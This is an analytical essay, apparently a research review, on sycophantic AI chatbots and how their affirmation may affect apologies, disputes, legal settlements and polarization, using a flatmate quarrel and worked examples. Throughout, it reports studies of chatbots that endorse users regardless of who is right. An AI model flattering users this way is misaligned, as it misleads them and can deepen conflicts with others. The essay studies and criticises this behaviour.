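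The affirming chatbot is fairly realistic. When Cheng and colleagues gave the same conversations to the ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5, these models endorsed users' actions about as often as the affirming chatbot did, or only slightly less. But no company sells anything like the critical chatbot, so the experiment compares a chatbot similar to 2025 products with one that hardly anyone would choose.

On 16 July 2026, *Science* published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University comments on the paper. Meng accepts that the experiments establish a causal link but questions the human baselines, because top-rated online comments and expert answers may not reflect how people treat each other in real life. Meng adds that "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng also worries that a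 less sycophantic AI might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

In a reply under the same title, Cheng's team argues that the right baseline depends on the role people expect AI to play. Many users treat AI as a neutral outside opinion, so the team compared it with outsiders who had no stake in the quarrel. It "remains an open question" whether close friends would differ from chatbots more or less than those outsiders did.

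The lack of a neutral chatbot is easier to fix. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the gap and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as quiet approval. If Maya asks whether the pans on the bed were OK and gets tips on sharing a kitchen, she may take that as a yes. But people can tell the difference when the replies are written carefully. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, had about 1,000 people rate how sycophantic replies to work and personal conflicts seemed. The replies were written at five levels, from critical through neutral to gushing. The ratings rose in the intended order, with neutral replies between critical and mildly supportive ones. The study measured only what people thought of the replies, not whether neutral replies made them more willing to apologize.

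Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared an affirming chatbot with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. To produce the neutral replies, the model first wrote a reply without any instruction to take a side, and a second pass removed any validation. A single conversation with the affirming chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one.

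That result is the best available test of the idea that affirmation works by making people think less about the other person, and it counts against that idea. It doesn't directly contradict study 3, because blaming Jonas less is different from feeling right oneself, and the team didn't report feeling in the right or repair intention for this experiment in the main paper. But together the two results suggest that a good part of the gap in study 3 came from the critical chatbot changing people's minds. A longer trial by the same team also supports this reading, because affirmed users felt more certain of their perspectives than users of a chatbot that challenged them, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one.

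The effect on Maya depends a lot on what the chatbot replaces. Its affirmation may keep her from apologizing to Jonas if she would otherwise have called a friend who tells her off, but it may change very little if she would have lain awake composing speeches to him.

It is also uncertain whether being less willing to apologize is a mistake. The top comment on each of the four Reddit posts had at least blamed the writer. In study 3, the researchers asked for quarrels in which either side might have a point, then assigned the verdict at random. The chatbot therefore surely affirmed some participants who were right and criticized some who owed nobody an apology.

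### From intentions to weeks of use

Participants in Cheng's experiments gave all their ratings right after the reply or the chat. The team then told them that the experimenters had assigned the chatbot's stance, so it was not a real judgment of them. Telling them was right, but it meant that nobody could check a week later whether the effect had lasted.

Intentions about a past quarrel are also hard to interpret. Someone may disagree that they should apologize because they feel justified, or because they apologized last year and the matter is closed. A better study would recruit people in the middle of a quarrel and, two weeks later, ask both them and the other person whether they had apologized.

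Some evidence suggests that people act on advice from chatbots. Luettgau and colleagues, as summarized in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), found that after 20-minute conversations, people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships. It is unclear whether they would follow encouragement to stand firm as readily as a tip about sleep.

The longest relevant experiment is a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,364 US adults. Participants in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal matters with a chatbot that affirmed them, challenged them or stayed neutral. Another group had no conversations. Easy approval could do damage on the topics discussed, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone.

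Affirmed participants ended up slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than participants who used the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations), but they did not spend less time with others. They were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family. Affirmation had no significant effect on intellectual humility, which might have fallen if affirmation made people more self-righteous in general.

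In another experiment by the same team, 592 people had a single conversation about a problem, then thought about discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the affirming chatbot expected that making themselves understood would take more effort (by 0.18 standard deviations), and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26). So even if the chatbot doesn't make Maya angrier with Jonas, it may make her less likely to ring her sister, who might have told her to wash his sheets.

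Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran a shorter study of advice, in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationship topics, such as setting boundaries or repairing strained relationships, for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a profile drawn from a questionnaire, and the third's had no personal information. By the end, participants whose chatbot remembered conversations or had no personal information were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than at the start, but those whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile were not.

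This pattern is puzzling because if AI advice in itself put people off asking friends, it should have done so in all three groups. The researchers suggest that a chatbot given questionnaire answers feels more like a machine and so replaces people less easily, but they proposed this after seeing the data. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so something else about the five days may have caused the decline. The study also didn't vary affirmation. The researchers noticed during a pilot that the model sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation, and they rewrote its instructions to stop this.

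Neither of these longer studies followed a particular quarrel to its end, so they provide little evidence about whether Maya and Jonas will make up. They do make it more plausible that repeated affirmation changes whom people turn to and how other people's company feels, though the effects they found are small.

### Chatbots that help people see the other side

In Study 3, people who talked to the critical chatbot were more willing to make amends than people who talked to the affirming one. A more hopeful reading of this result is that a short chat may be able to make someone more conciliatory, but the critical chatbot criticized everyone, whether they deserved it or not.

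A few researchers are trying chatbots that help both people understand each other instead of giving a verdict. *ASIDE* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) first surveyed young adults in romantic relationships. Among those who had used AI after a quarrel, 64% wanted emotional relief and 56% used it to work out the other person's thoughts or motives. In interviews, one person called the AI's feedback "very fair" and felt less sad afterwards. Another complained that her partner's AI, which had only his account, had "kept exaggerating and deepening the conflict".

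The team, based in China and Singapore, then built a system that replays a couple's text-message quarrel as a scene with two pixel-art figures. A thought bubble above each figure shows the AI's guess at what that person was feeling. Each partner first works alone, correcting the guesses about their own feelings and then rewriting the guesses about the other's. Once both have finished, they watch the scene together and see where their readings differed. Ten couples tried it on real quarrels and described it as a way of stepping back from the argument and looking at it from the same side.

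The study had ten couples and no control group, and couples who agree to revisit a quarrel together are probably not the ones in most trouble, so it shows only that the method is workable. In an early trial with three couples, when people had to think about their partner's feelings first, their own sometimes softened before they had written them down. This fits the idea that attention to the other person matters, though the experiment with the neutral chatbot does not.

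In *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026), a study of couples who shared a chatbot, participants reported that the chatbot encouraged them to validate each other's feelings and not to fixate on who was right. Affirmation may therefore help in a quarrel when it comes from the other person.

An ordinary chatbot could borrow part of this by asking Maya how the evening looked to Jonas. But Zhang and colleagues cite a series of 25 experiments in which imagining another person's perspective did not make people any better at judging it, while getting it from that person did. A chatbot that has heard only from Maya can't tell her Jonas's perspective, but it can suggest that she ask him.

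## How grievances become disputes when each side has an adviser

Two people can each become surer that they are right and still reconcile. The outcome depends on whether one complains, how the other responds, and whether any offer is acceptable to both. Sociologists and economists studied these steps long before chatbots, and their findings help show where affirmation could matter.

### Naming, blaming and claiming

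*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the path to a dispute into three steps. *Naming* means recognizing that an experience has been harmful. *Blaming* turns the harm into a *grievance*, the belief that someone else is at fault and could do something about it. *Claiming* means telling that person and asking for a remedy. If the person refuses, even partly, or delays in a way that feels like stalling, the two have a dispute.

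Their main example is shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation. The workers used to assume that ten years on the job would leave them short of breath. Asbestosis became grounds for compensation only after they came to see their breathing as a problem. A sick worker then had to hold the employer or the manufacturer responsible, and ask for money. Most harmful experiences never lead to a claim, because people don't notice the harm, blame nobody, or complain only to friends and family.

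Whoever listens to the complaint can influence every step. Friends may treat an experience as an injury or as trivial, and may encourage the person to speak up or to drop it. Felstiner and colleagues also describe a client who talks to a lawyer and comes away believing that the other side acted in bad faith rather than by mistake. This changes the dispute even if the other side doesn't know about it. The dispute may now go further, because people are more likely to complain when they think someone harmed them on purpose.

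A chatbot could have the same influence on Maya. At first the pans may just irritate her. If the chatbot replies that she is entitled to a usable kitchen, it helps her name an injury. If it agrees that Jonas thinks she is his maid, it helps her blame him for a motive that can't be confirmed from her account. If it approves her plan to demand a written cleaning rota, it helps her make a claim. Jonas then shows the demand to his own chatbot, which may reply that nobody should have to take orders at home. His chatbot matters as much as hers, because Maya's demand becomes a dispute only if he refuses it.

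Affirmation could also end the process early. If Maya comes away feeling that she has discussed the pans enough, as people did in one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, she may never mention them to Jonas, and her grievance would remain without becoming a dispute.

### Where most grievances stop

Miller and Sarat (1980), in *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*, used a telephone survey of about 1,000 households in each of five US court districts to estimate how many grievances get through each step. Interviewers asked households about problems of 33 kinds from the previous three years, including accidents, faulty goods, debts and discrimination. The survey covered only problems that were worth at least $1,000 (roughly $4,000 today) or similarly serious. About 42% of households reported at least one such problem.

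| Out of 1,000 grievances | All types | Accidents and injuries | Discrimination | Problems after a divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Led to a claim | 718 | 857 | 294 | 879 |
| Became a dispute | 449 | 201 | 216 | 765 |
| Involved a lawyer | 103 | 116 | 29 | 588 |
| Reached a court | 50 | 38 | 8 | 451 |

More than seven in ten grievances led to a claim, but only one in 20 reached a court. Miller and Sarat concluded that Americans readily seek redress when a lot is at stake. The survey could count only harms that people had already noticed, so this conclusion does not necessarily conflict with the view that most harmful experiences drop out early. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981) point out in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* that an injury nobody perceives cannot be recorded.

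These rates allow a rough estimate of what affirmation could do on each side. If it persuaded a tenth of the people who now drop a grievance to make a claim, and the other rates stayed the same, there would be about 18 more disputes per 1,000 grievances. If it instead persuaded a tenth of the people who now accept a claim to resist it, there would be about 27 more. Affirming the person who receives a complaint could therefore cause at least as much conflict as affirming the person who makes it. In both cases, nearly all the extra disputes would stay out of court.

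The survey is a poor guide to quarrels like the one about the pans, because it left out conflicts within a household and followed up only grievances that were already over. Friends and flatmates may drop far more of their complaints than customers do, because they have a relationship to protect.

### When a deal is possible

Suppose Maya lent Jonas €10,000 instead of €400, and the only record is an ambiguous text message. He calls it a gift, and she is ready to sue. A trial would cost each of them €2,000, which neither would get back.

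Maya should accept any offer that is better than what she expects from a trial, which is her chance of winning times €10,000, minus her €2,000 in costs. Jonas should pay any amount smaller than what he expects to lose, which is the chance he gives her times €10,000, plus his own €2,000. A deal is possible if the least she would accept is no more than the most he would pay. Rearranged, the condition is:

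(plaintiff's estimate of winning − defendant's estimate of the plaintiff winning) × stake ≤ combined costs

The combined costs here are €4,000, so the two estimates can differ by up to 0.4.

| | Maya's estimate of her chance | Jonas's estimate of her chance | Least she accepts | Most he pays | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No affirmation | 0.60 | 0.40 | €4,000 | €6,000 | Yes |
| Only Maya affirmed | 0.75 | 0.40 | €5,500 | €6,000 | Yes |
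| Both affirmed | 0.75 | 0.25 | €5,500 | €4,500 | No |

Maya and Jonas each have a reason to want an encouraging adviser, but both are worse off if both have one. If Maya's chatbot raises her confidence and Jonas's doesn't raise his, she may benefit, because a deal is still possible and she will hold out for a better one. If both chatbots are encouraging, Maya and Jonas go to court. With a real chance of winning of 50%, she then ends up with €3,000 on average and he pays €7,000. A settlement at €5,000 would have left each of them €2,000 better off.

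The shift of 15 percentage points is invented, and a shift of that size would matter only in some disputes. If Maya and Jonas had both started at 0.5, the same shifts would have left a gap of 0.3, and they could still have settled. Affirmation is most likely to prevent a settlement when two people already disagree substantially about who would win.

Chatbots could also lower legal costs by drafting the papers. Cheaper lawsuits leave less to save by settling. If each side's costs fell to €1,000, the estimates could differ by at most 0.2 before settlement failed, so even the original pair would be at the limit. But cheaper lawsuits also make Maya's threat to sue more believable, so Jonas may pay up. This matters most for small debts, because it makes no sense to spend €2,000 to recover €400.

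People can become too optimistic without a chatbot. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* says that the two sides of a legal dispute often fail to settle when both are optimistic about winning in court. It also cites research in which spouses overestimated their own share of household tasks such as cooking, cleaning and shopping. Maya and Jonas, for example, may each sincerely believe they do most of the washing-up.

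### Experiments on bargaining

Economists call it a *self-serving bias* when people judge what is fair, or what a court would decide, in their own favor. In *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), 98 business students bargained in pairs over a lawsuit about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. The plaintiff wanted $100,000. Both students read the same 27 pages of evidence, then guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same pages. They had incentives to guess accurately. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and each lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. The money was imaginary, but the results counted toward their grades.

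Among the 26 pairs who bargained without further instructions, the plaintiff's guess averaged about $21,800 higher than the defendant's, and nine pairs (35%) failed to settle. The students in the other 23 pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their guesses differed by about $4,700, and one pair (4%) failed to settle. The samples are small, but the difference is large and unlikely to be due to chance.

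In an earlier experiment, people who read the evidence before they knew which side they would argue showed no self-serving bias and settled more easily. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment with largely similar results. Much of the problem seems to come from reading the evidence as a partisan. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, trace the bias to selective evaluation of information and report that it also appeared in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

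Telling people about the bias made no difference. They expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. The warning banners on affirming chatbots failed in a similar way.

Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case is almost the opposite of what an affirming chatbot does. If Maya already reads the text message in her own favor, more arguments for her side could widen the gap between her estimate and Jonas's. But even a sycophantic chatbot may raise some points against her that she would not have thought of alone, which could help explain why Conlon and Schwardmann's participants ended up closer together. A chatbot can be friendly to Maya and still help her settle if it gets her to think about the weak points in her case.

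Views about fairness, as well as estimates of winning, can prevent a settlement. Among the ten pairs who failed to settle, the two guesses differed by an average of $41,800. Fighting to the end cost a pair at least $50,000 in fees, so by the settlement condition a typical failing pair could have made a deal at the start. Loewenstein's explanation, reported in Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, is that people will often take a loss to avoid a payoff they see as unfair. People also tend to find outcomes fair when they come out ahead. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found this tendency among negotiators who faced a costly strike if they didn't agree.

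Affirmation could therefore prevent a settlement without changing anyone's estimate of their chances of winning. If Maya's chatbot convinces her that she is completely in the right, she may find an offer of €5,000 insulting and refuse it. This is closer to what Cheng and colleagues measured, since they asked people how right they felt, not what they thought a judge would decide.

None of these bargainers had a chatbot, so the link from affirmation to failed settlements is an inference from separate experiments. A direct test could reuse the motorcycle case and compare how many pairs settle after preparing with affirming chatbots, with chatbots that ask about the weaknesses in each side's case, or with no chatbot.

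Human advisers are not neutral either, so a fair comparison should include them. Stark and Milyavsky cite earlier research in which lawyers and law students tended to become overconfident when they represented a side. For someone who would have hired a lawyer, a chatbot may replace one partisan adviser with another. But in Miller and Sarat's survey, people used lawyers in fewer than a quarter of disputes, so chatbots could bring a partisan adviser into many of the others.

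### Bystanders who choose the same side

Many quarrels involve friends, relatives or neighbors who have to decide whom to support. *A solution to the mysteries of morality* (DeScioli and Kurzban, 2013) argues that moral judgment evolved to help bystanders make this choice. *The side-taking hypothesis for moral judgment* (DeScioli, 2016) illustrates the idea with a desert island. If you are alone there with a huge man who demands your food, telling him that stealing is wrong won't help. If fifty other people live on the island, a moral argument may be your best defense, because it can bring them to your side.

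The fifty bystanders want to avoid fighting one another. They could all support the more powerful person, but that person would soon learn to exploit everyone else. They could each support their own friends and family, but then the two sides would often be evenly matched, and a small dispute could grow into a large fight. Or they could oppose whoever had behaved worse. If they share moral rules, they will end up on the same side without always favoring the same person. This works only if people will sometimes side against their friends.

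If Maya's sister tells her that putting greasy pans on someone's bed went too far, Maya loses a supporter and learns how other people are likely to see the quarrel. Both are reasons to apologize. A chatbot that always takes her side gives her neither. If Jonas has such a chatbot too, they both feel supported, much like two people with equally large groups of friends.

A chatbot is a weak ally, though, because it can't shun Jonas or help throw him out. It gives Maya confidence without giving her more power. If their mutual friends hear about the pans, they can still agree that she went too far. The greater danger is that she never tells them, because the chatbot has already given her the support she wanted.

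A less sycophantic chatbot could help bystanders agree. Hundreds of millions of people consult the same few models, so if a model gave the same verdict on the same facts no matter who asked, Maya, Jonas and their friends could use it as a shared outside opinion. Sycophancy undermines this by making the verdict depend on who is asking. A consistent chatbot would still need both accounts, since the two flatmates would describe the evening differently.

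DeScioli and Kurzban's account is a hypothesis about evolution, and they did not design it to explain chatbots. DeScioli prefers it to theories that treat morality as a tool for cooperation because people often condemn acts that harm nobody. Even if the hypothesis is wrong, disputes can grow when outsiders take sides. DeScioli cites studies of small societies without strong policing, where trivial squabbles drew in hundreds of people because outsiders sided with their family and friends.

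Agreement among bystanders can also be unjust, because sharing a rule is enough to put them on the same side, even if the rule is a bad one. Whole communities have united against blasphemers and same-sex couples, and people targeted this way may badly need an ally who never changes sides.

### Disputes that ought to happen

Felstiner and colleagues suspected that American society had too little conflict, and wanted to know why so few people who suffer harm get any redress. One suggestion was that Americans value self-reliance so highly that they don't like to admit, even to themselves, that someone has got the better of them. People who blame themselves are also less likely to see an experience as an injury or to complain about it.

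"The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes" describes a Chicago television program about a woman whom police had strip-searched over a routine traffic offence. She had sued the police department and won. Hundreds of women then phoned the station with similar stories. The paper suggests that her victory had turned shame into outrage. A chatbot could have a similar effect on a person who describes such a search and wonders whether it was their own fault. It may start a dispute by telling them that the police were wrong, but few people would think the dispute a bad thing.

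Affirmation may be particularly useful against discrimination. In Miller and Sarat's survey, only 29% of people who reported discrimination asked for a remedy, and another 27% complained without asking for anything. Of those who asked, 58% got nothing. Free lawyers and lower court fees mainly help people who already have a dispute, so Felstiner and colleagues feared that such reforms could increase inequality. A chatbot can help earlier, when someone is still wondering whether they have been treated unfairly. Some lawyers also talked customers out of complaints for fear of offending local businesses that might become clients, whereas a chatbot doesn't depend on those businesses for work.

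Persistence can also help claimants. Among claimants who eventually reached an agreement, 67% of those who had met resistance got everything they asked for, compared with 40% of those who had not. The comparison is not quite fair, because the second group included many accident claims, which usually ended quickly in a compromise. Still, Miller and Sarat concluded that people often have to go through a dispute to get everything they are owed.

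But chatbots affirm the powerful too. A worker may hear from one that her employer has treated her unfairly, while her manager hears from another that he was right to refuse her a promotion. She is then more likely to complain and he is more likely to resist, and the employer can usually better afford a long dispute. The argument from justice therefore supports affirming people who are right rather than everyone. Private support from a chatbot is also limited because the chatbot can't join a tenants' association, whereas neighbors who hear a tenant's complaint may form one with her.

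Support does not have to make a dispute worse, either. Felstiner and colleagues contrast courts with psychotherapy, in which a therapist lets clients express anger without judging it, then encourages them to examine their own reactions and understand the other person's motives. A chatbot could do the same for Maya, then ask her for the weakest points in her case and help her draft an offer. With the original estimates of 0.6 and 0.4, an offer to settle the loan for €5,000, payable in monthly instalments, could suit her and Jonas better than going to court.

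## Kinds of polarization, and how like-minded groups become more extreme

A settlement can end the dispute between Maya and Jonas, but political camps have no single dispute to settle. "Polarization" refers to several ways they can become more divided, and affirmation by chatbots could increase one kind without changing the others.

### Ten people and a rent cap

In a hypothetical town of ten people, five belong to a party called the Larks and five to a party called the Owls. The town is debating a cap on rents. On a scale from −5 (strongly against) to +5 (strongly for), the Larks are at +3, +3, +1, −1 and −1, and the Owls are at −3, −3, −1, +1 and +1.

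*Attitude extremity* is how far a person's view lies from the midpoint, on either side, and it averages 1.8 in the town. *Issue polarization* is the distance between people's or camps' positions. The Larks average +1 and the Owls −1, so the gap between the parties is 2. *Partisan sorting* is how closely people's views line up with their party. Guessing that all supporters of the cap were Larks and all opponents were Owls would be correct for six people out of ten.

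*Affective polarization* is how much more people dislike the opposing camp than their own. Surveys usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). If the townspeople give their own party 70 on average and the other party 40, their affective polarization is 30. Suppose they also rate their certainty about the cap at 5 out of 10.

Here are four things that could happen next, each starting from the same town.

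| Event | Average extremity | Gap between parties | Parties guessed correctly | Affective polarization | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting point) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 6 of 10 | 30 | 5 |
| The two Larks against the cap and the two Owls for it swap parties | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10 of 10 | 30 | 5 |
| Rents soar, and every Lark moves to +4 and every Owl to +3 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 5 of 10 | 30 | 5 |
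| In a bitter election, people at +3 and −3 soften to +1 and −1, but ratings of the other party fall to 20 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 6 of 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Everyone talks to an affirming chatbot and becomes surer, but nobody's position moves | 1.8 | 2.0 | 6 of 10 | 30 | 8 |

When four people swap parties, the gap between the parties nearly doubles, even though nobody changes their mind about rents. When rents soar, people hold much more extreme views but agree with each other more. After the bitter election, they are closer on the issue but like each other less.

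The chatbot changes only certainty, so a survey of people's positions and their feelings about the parties would show no change. Certainty still matters, because people who are surer of a view are probably harder to talk out of it later. Certainty is also close to what Cheng and colleagues measured.

### From the risky shift to group polarization

*Group polarization* is the tendency of like-minded people to hold more extreme views after discussion than before. The name is slightly confusing because it describes a change within one group, which may have no opponents.

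Researchers discovered group polarization by accident. In a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, Stoner (1961) compared the choices people make alone with those they make together. Sunstein (1999) describes the experiment in *The Law of Group Polarization*. Male graduate students of management read twelve problems, including one about a person with a secure job for life who could join a new company. The students chose the lowest probability of the company being financially sound that would justify taking the new job. They answered alone, then agreed on an answer as a group, then answered privately again. All but one of the groups shifted toward risk, contrary to the conventional wisdom that committees are cautious. When the students answered privately again, 39% of their answers were riskier than before,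 16% were more cautious and 45% were the same.

Other researchers soon replicated this "risky shift", but they also found decisions on which groups became more cautious, such as whether to marry or whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. The direction of the shift depended on how the members had leaned beforehand, and groups that started further from the middle moved further.

The same thing happened with political attitudes. In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni had French students, who tended to like Charles de Gaulle and dislike Americans, discuss both. After discussion, the students liked de Gaulle more and Americans less. Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology* gives the sample as 140 boys at secondary school. In 1970, David Myers and George Bishop found that discussion widened the gap between groups of more and less racially prejudiced students.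 Group polarization on both sides of an issue thus produces issue polarization between them.

Myers and Helmut Lamm reviewed the field in 1976, and Daniel Isenberg did so again in 1986. *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995) puts the number of studies at more than 200.

Sunstein calls group polarization a "law," but it is a tendency with known exceptions. Diverse groups of citizens do not systematically polarize in discussions run by the political scientist James Fishkin, where they receive prepared material on each issue. Sunstein (2000) attributes this to the material, since in the usual experiment all the arguments come from the participants. Juries are another partial exception. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members and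 found that juries awarded more money than their median member had favored beforehand. Even low awards rose, whereas group polarization would have pushed them down. The paper's explanation is that arguments for a higher award, such as the need to send a company a message, are easier to make than arguments for a lower one.

Grievances may work in a similar way. A friend or a chatbot can easily write "You deserve better than this," but the case for letting something go is often harder to put into words. If so, talking over a grievance could raise people's demands even if those demands started out mild.

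### Boulder and Colorado Springs

For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) brought together 63 Colorado citizens from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. In small groups with others from their own city, they discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and conservatives became more conservative.

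Views within each camp also became more alike. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), by the same researchers, adds that this happened even in anonymous statements of opinion, so people weren't just saying what others in their group wanted to hear.

The experiment was small and included only like-minded groups, so it can't show what the same people would have done in mixed groups. But it does show why sorting matters. Before the four people in the imaginary town swapped parties, the Larks disagreed about rents, and a party meeting would have included arguments on both sides. After the swap, every Lark supports the cap and every Owl opposes it. If each party then holds a meeting, and one party's members all end up at +2.5 and the other's at −2.5, the gap between the parties grows from 3.6 to 5, and neither has any internal disagreement left.

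The process can also reinforce itself. Sunstein points out that members who dislike a group's direction tend to leave, which removes the people who might have slowed the shift. In *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (2019), he applies the idea to feuds, in which people talk only to their own side and grow more outraged.

### One-sided arguments

One of the two main explanations of group polarization is that members hear mostly arguments for one side. Each person knows some of the arguments about an issue, mostly those for their own side. When like-minded people talk, each hears new reasons for what they already thought.

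People's views also shift when researchers give them new arguments without telling them what anyone else thinks. This suggests that a chatbot could have the same effect, since it can give a person many new arguments without a group discussion.

A sharper test used groups split evenly between two sides. The sides should move closer if arguments drive the change, because each hears reasons it had not considered, but apart if people are mainly comparing themselves with others on their own side. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* (Vinokur and Burnstein, 1978) reports two such experiments with 455 students. They showed large *depolarization*, a narrowing of the distance between the sides, and a much smaller amount of ordinary polarization. The sides converged most on obscure facts, such as the US population in 1900, and least on familiar public questions, such as the death penalty, where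 most people had probably heard the arguments already.

A chatbot's effect should therefore depend on whether its arguments are more or less one-sided than those the user already knows. Suppose a Lark knows eight arguments for the rent cap and two against, and the chatbot adds six for and four against, roughly the mix in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. The share in favor falls from 80% to 70%. If all the arguments carry equal weight, the Lark should become more moderate, even though most of the chatbot's arguments favored the cap. A person who began with five arguments each way would go from 50% to 55% and start to lean towards the cap. So a mildly sycophantic chatbot could moderate committed people while pushing undecided people towards one side.

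This kind of moderation is less likely in a private quarrel, because a chatbot that has heard only Maya's account can offer few new arguments against her.

### Hearing your own argument repeated

Stating a view during a discussion can also make it more extreme. To separate the effects of talking and listening, Brauer and colleagues formed 35 groups of four students who broadly agreed on five political issues. The students met in pairs for one minute at a time and took turns giving their opinion on an assigned issue while the other listened. A schedule determined how often each student spoke about an issue (up to six times) and how often they heard about it (up to five).

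At the end, the students rated their views on a scale with 14 steps between the midpoint and either end. Each time a student had stated a view, it became about 0.09 steps more extreme, so stating it six times added about half a step. Hearing other people's views more often had no reliable effect by itself. Hearing from each additional person added about 0.21 steps, though this result was borderline statistically significant.

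Stating a view had a stronger effect in groups whose members reused one another's arguments, and the effect was strongest when listeners repeated a speaker's own arguments back. In a second experiment, Brauer's team told one member of each group either to reuse the others' arguments or to avoid doing so. Repeated statements had a larger effect in the groups where that member reused arguments, but on average those groups did not become reliably more extreme than the others.

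A chatbot could easily reproduce this part of a group discussion. Maya explains what happened, the chatbot restates her case in better prose, and she explains it again with more detail. The chatbot can keep this up longer than even a patient friend would. However, the effect in the experiment was small, and the argument was repeated by another person who seemed to have found it worth using. Maya may give less weight to repetition by a machine. If the number of different people matters more than the number of repetitions, a chatbot also counts as one person at most.

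### Keeping up with the group

The other main explanation is *social comparison*. Many people like to think of themselves as a little braver, fairer or more committed than average. When a discussion reveals that the rest of the group is more extreme than they had assumed, they take a more extreme position to stay above average. If everyone does this, the whole group shifts. People shift even when they only learn the others' positions and hear no arguments, though in the risk experiments this shift was about half as large as the one discussion produced.

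Maya can't keep her standing among her peers by talking to a chatbot. She doesn't risk losing its respect by seeming soft on Jonas, as she might with a fellow tenant, and she has no reason to want to be slightly angrier than it is. A reply such as "anyone would be angry" does make a claim about other people, which could shift her position a little. But those people are imaginary and hold no particular position for her to exceed.

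How much the absence of social comparison matters depends on whether polarization requires it, which researchers disputed in 1977. Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron maintained that comparison gives people the motive to shift their views, and that arguments only make the shift easier. Burnstein and Vinokur (1977), in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, replied that polarization can occur without comparison and that comparison alone doesn't produce it. On Sanders and Baron's account, a private chat should have little polarizing effect, whereas Burnstein and Vinokur's account implies that a chatbot with sufficiently one-sided arguments could produce most of a group's effect. Sunstein, drawing partly on Isenberg's review, reports strong support for both explanations, so a chatbot probably has some but not all of a group's effect.

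### Belonging to a side

Social identity also contributes to polarization. The psychologist John Turner and colleagues proposed that people adjust their opinions towards their image of a typical member of their group. When a group leans one way, that image is more extreme than the group's real average. A sense of shared fate strengthens polarization, as does the presence of a rival group.

Sunstein describes a 1990 experiment by Russell Spears and colleagues that is especially relevant to chatbots. Students discussed issues such as nuclear power and affirmative action by computer, either from separate rooms or from desks facing each other. The researchers told some that they were taking part as members of a group of first-year psychology students, and treated the others as individuals. Everyone learned which view people like them tended to hold. Both the largest and the smallest shifts in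 views occurred among students in separate rooms. The largest was among those who thought of themselves as group members, and the smallest among those who thought of themselves as individuals.

Someone alone with a chatbot, thinking about their own life, is in a similar situation to the students who shifted least. The comparison is imperfect because those students were exchanging messages with other people, but it suggests being alone at a screen doesn't polarize people much unless they have a group in mind.

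Members of a group can also act together, because they learn that others share their anger and can agree to vote, strike or stop speaking to someone. If a chatbot separately tells a thousand people that they are right, none of them learns from it that the others feel the same way.

### Many private quarrels

Maya's chatbot affirms her view of the dispute over Jonas's pans, while other people's chatbots affirm their views about a sister's wedding list, an unfair manager or a neighbor's dog. Each person may become surer of being right and less willing to apologize. But their disputes are unrelated, and most are with people they know.

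The example of the Larks and Owls shows why this need not make the parties dislike each other more. Suppose each of the ten people has a private quarrel, a chatbot affirms all of them, and each person's rating of their opponent's party falls by 5 points. (In reality the rating might not fall at all, since few people would blame a whole party for a private quarrel.) If half of the quarrels are within a party, people's average ratings of their own party and the other party both fall by 2.5 points, and affective polarization stays at 30. But people tend to live and work with others like themselves, so more of the quarrels may be within a party. If eight of the ten are, average ratings fall by 4 points for people's own party and 1 point for the other. Affective polarization, on the standard measure, then falls to 27 even though the town is angrier.

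Certainty scattered across unrelated personal disputes could still do a lot of damage by ending friendships and marriages and estranging siblings. Surveys about political parties would not measure that damage.

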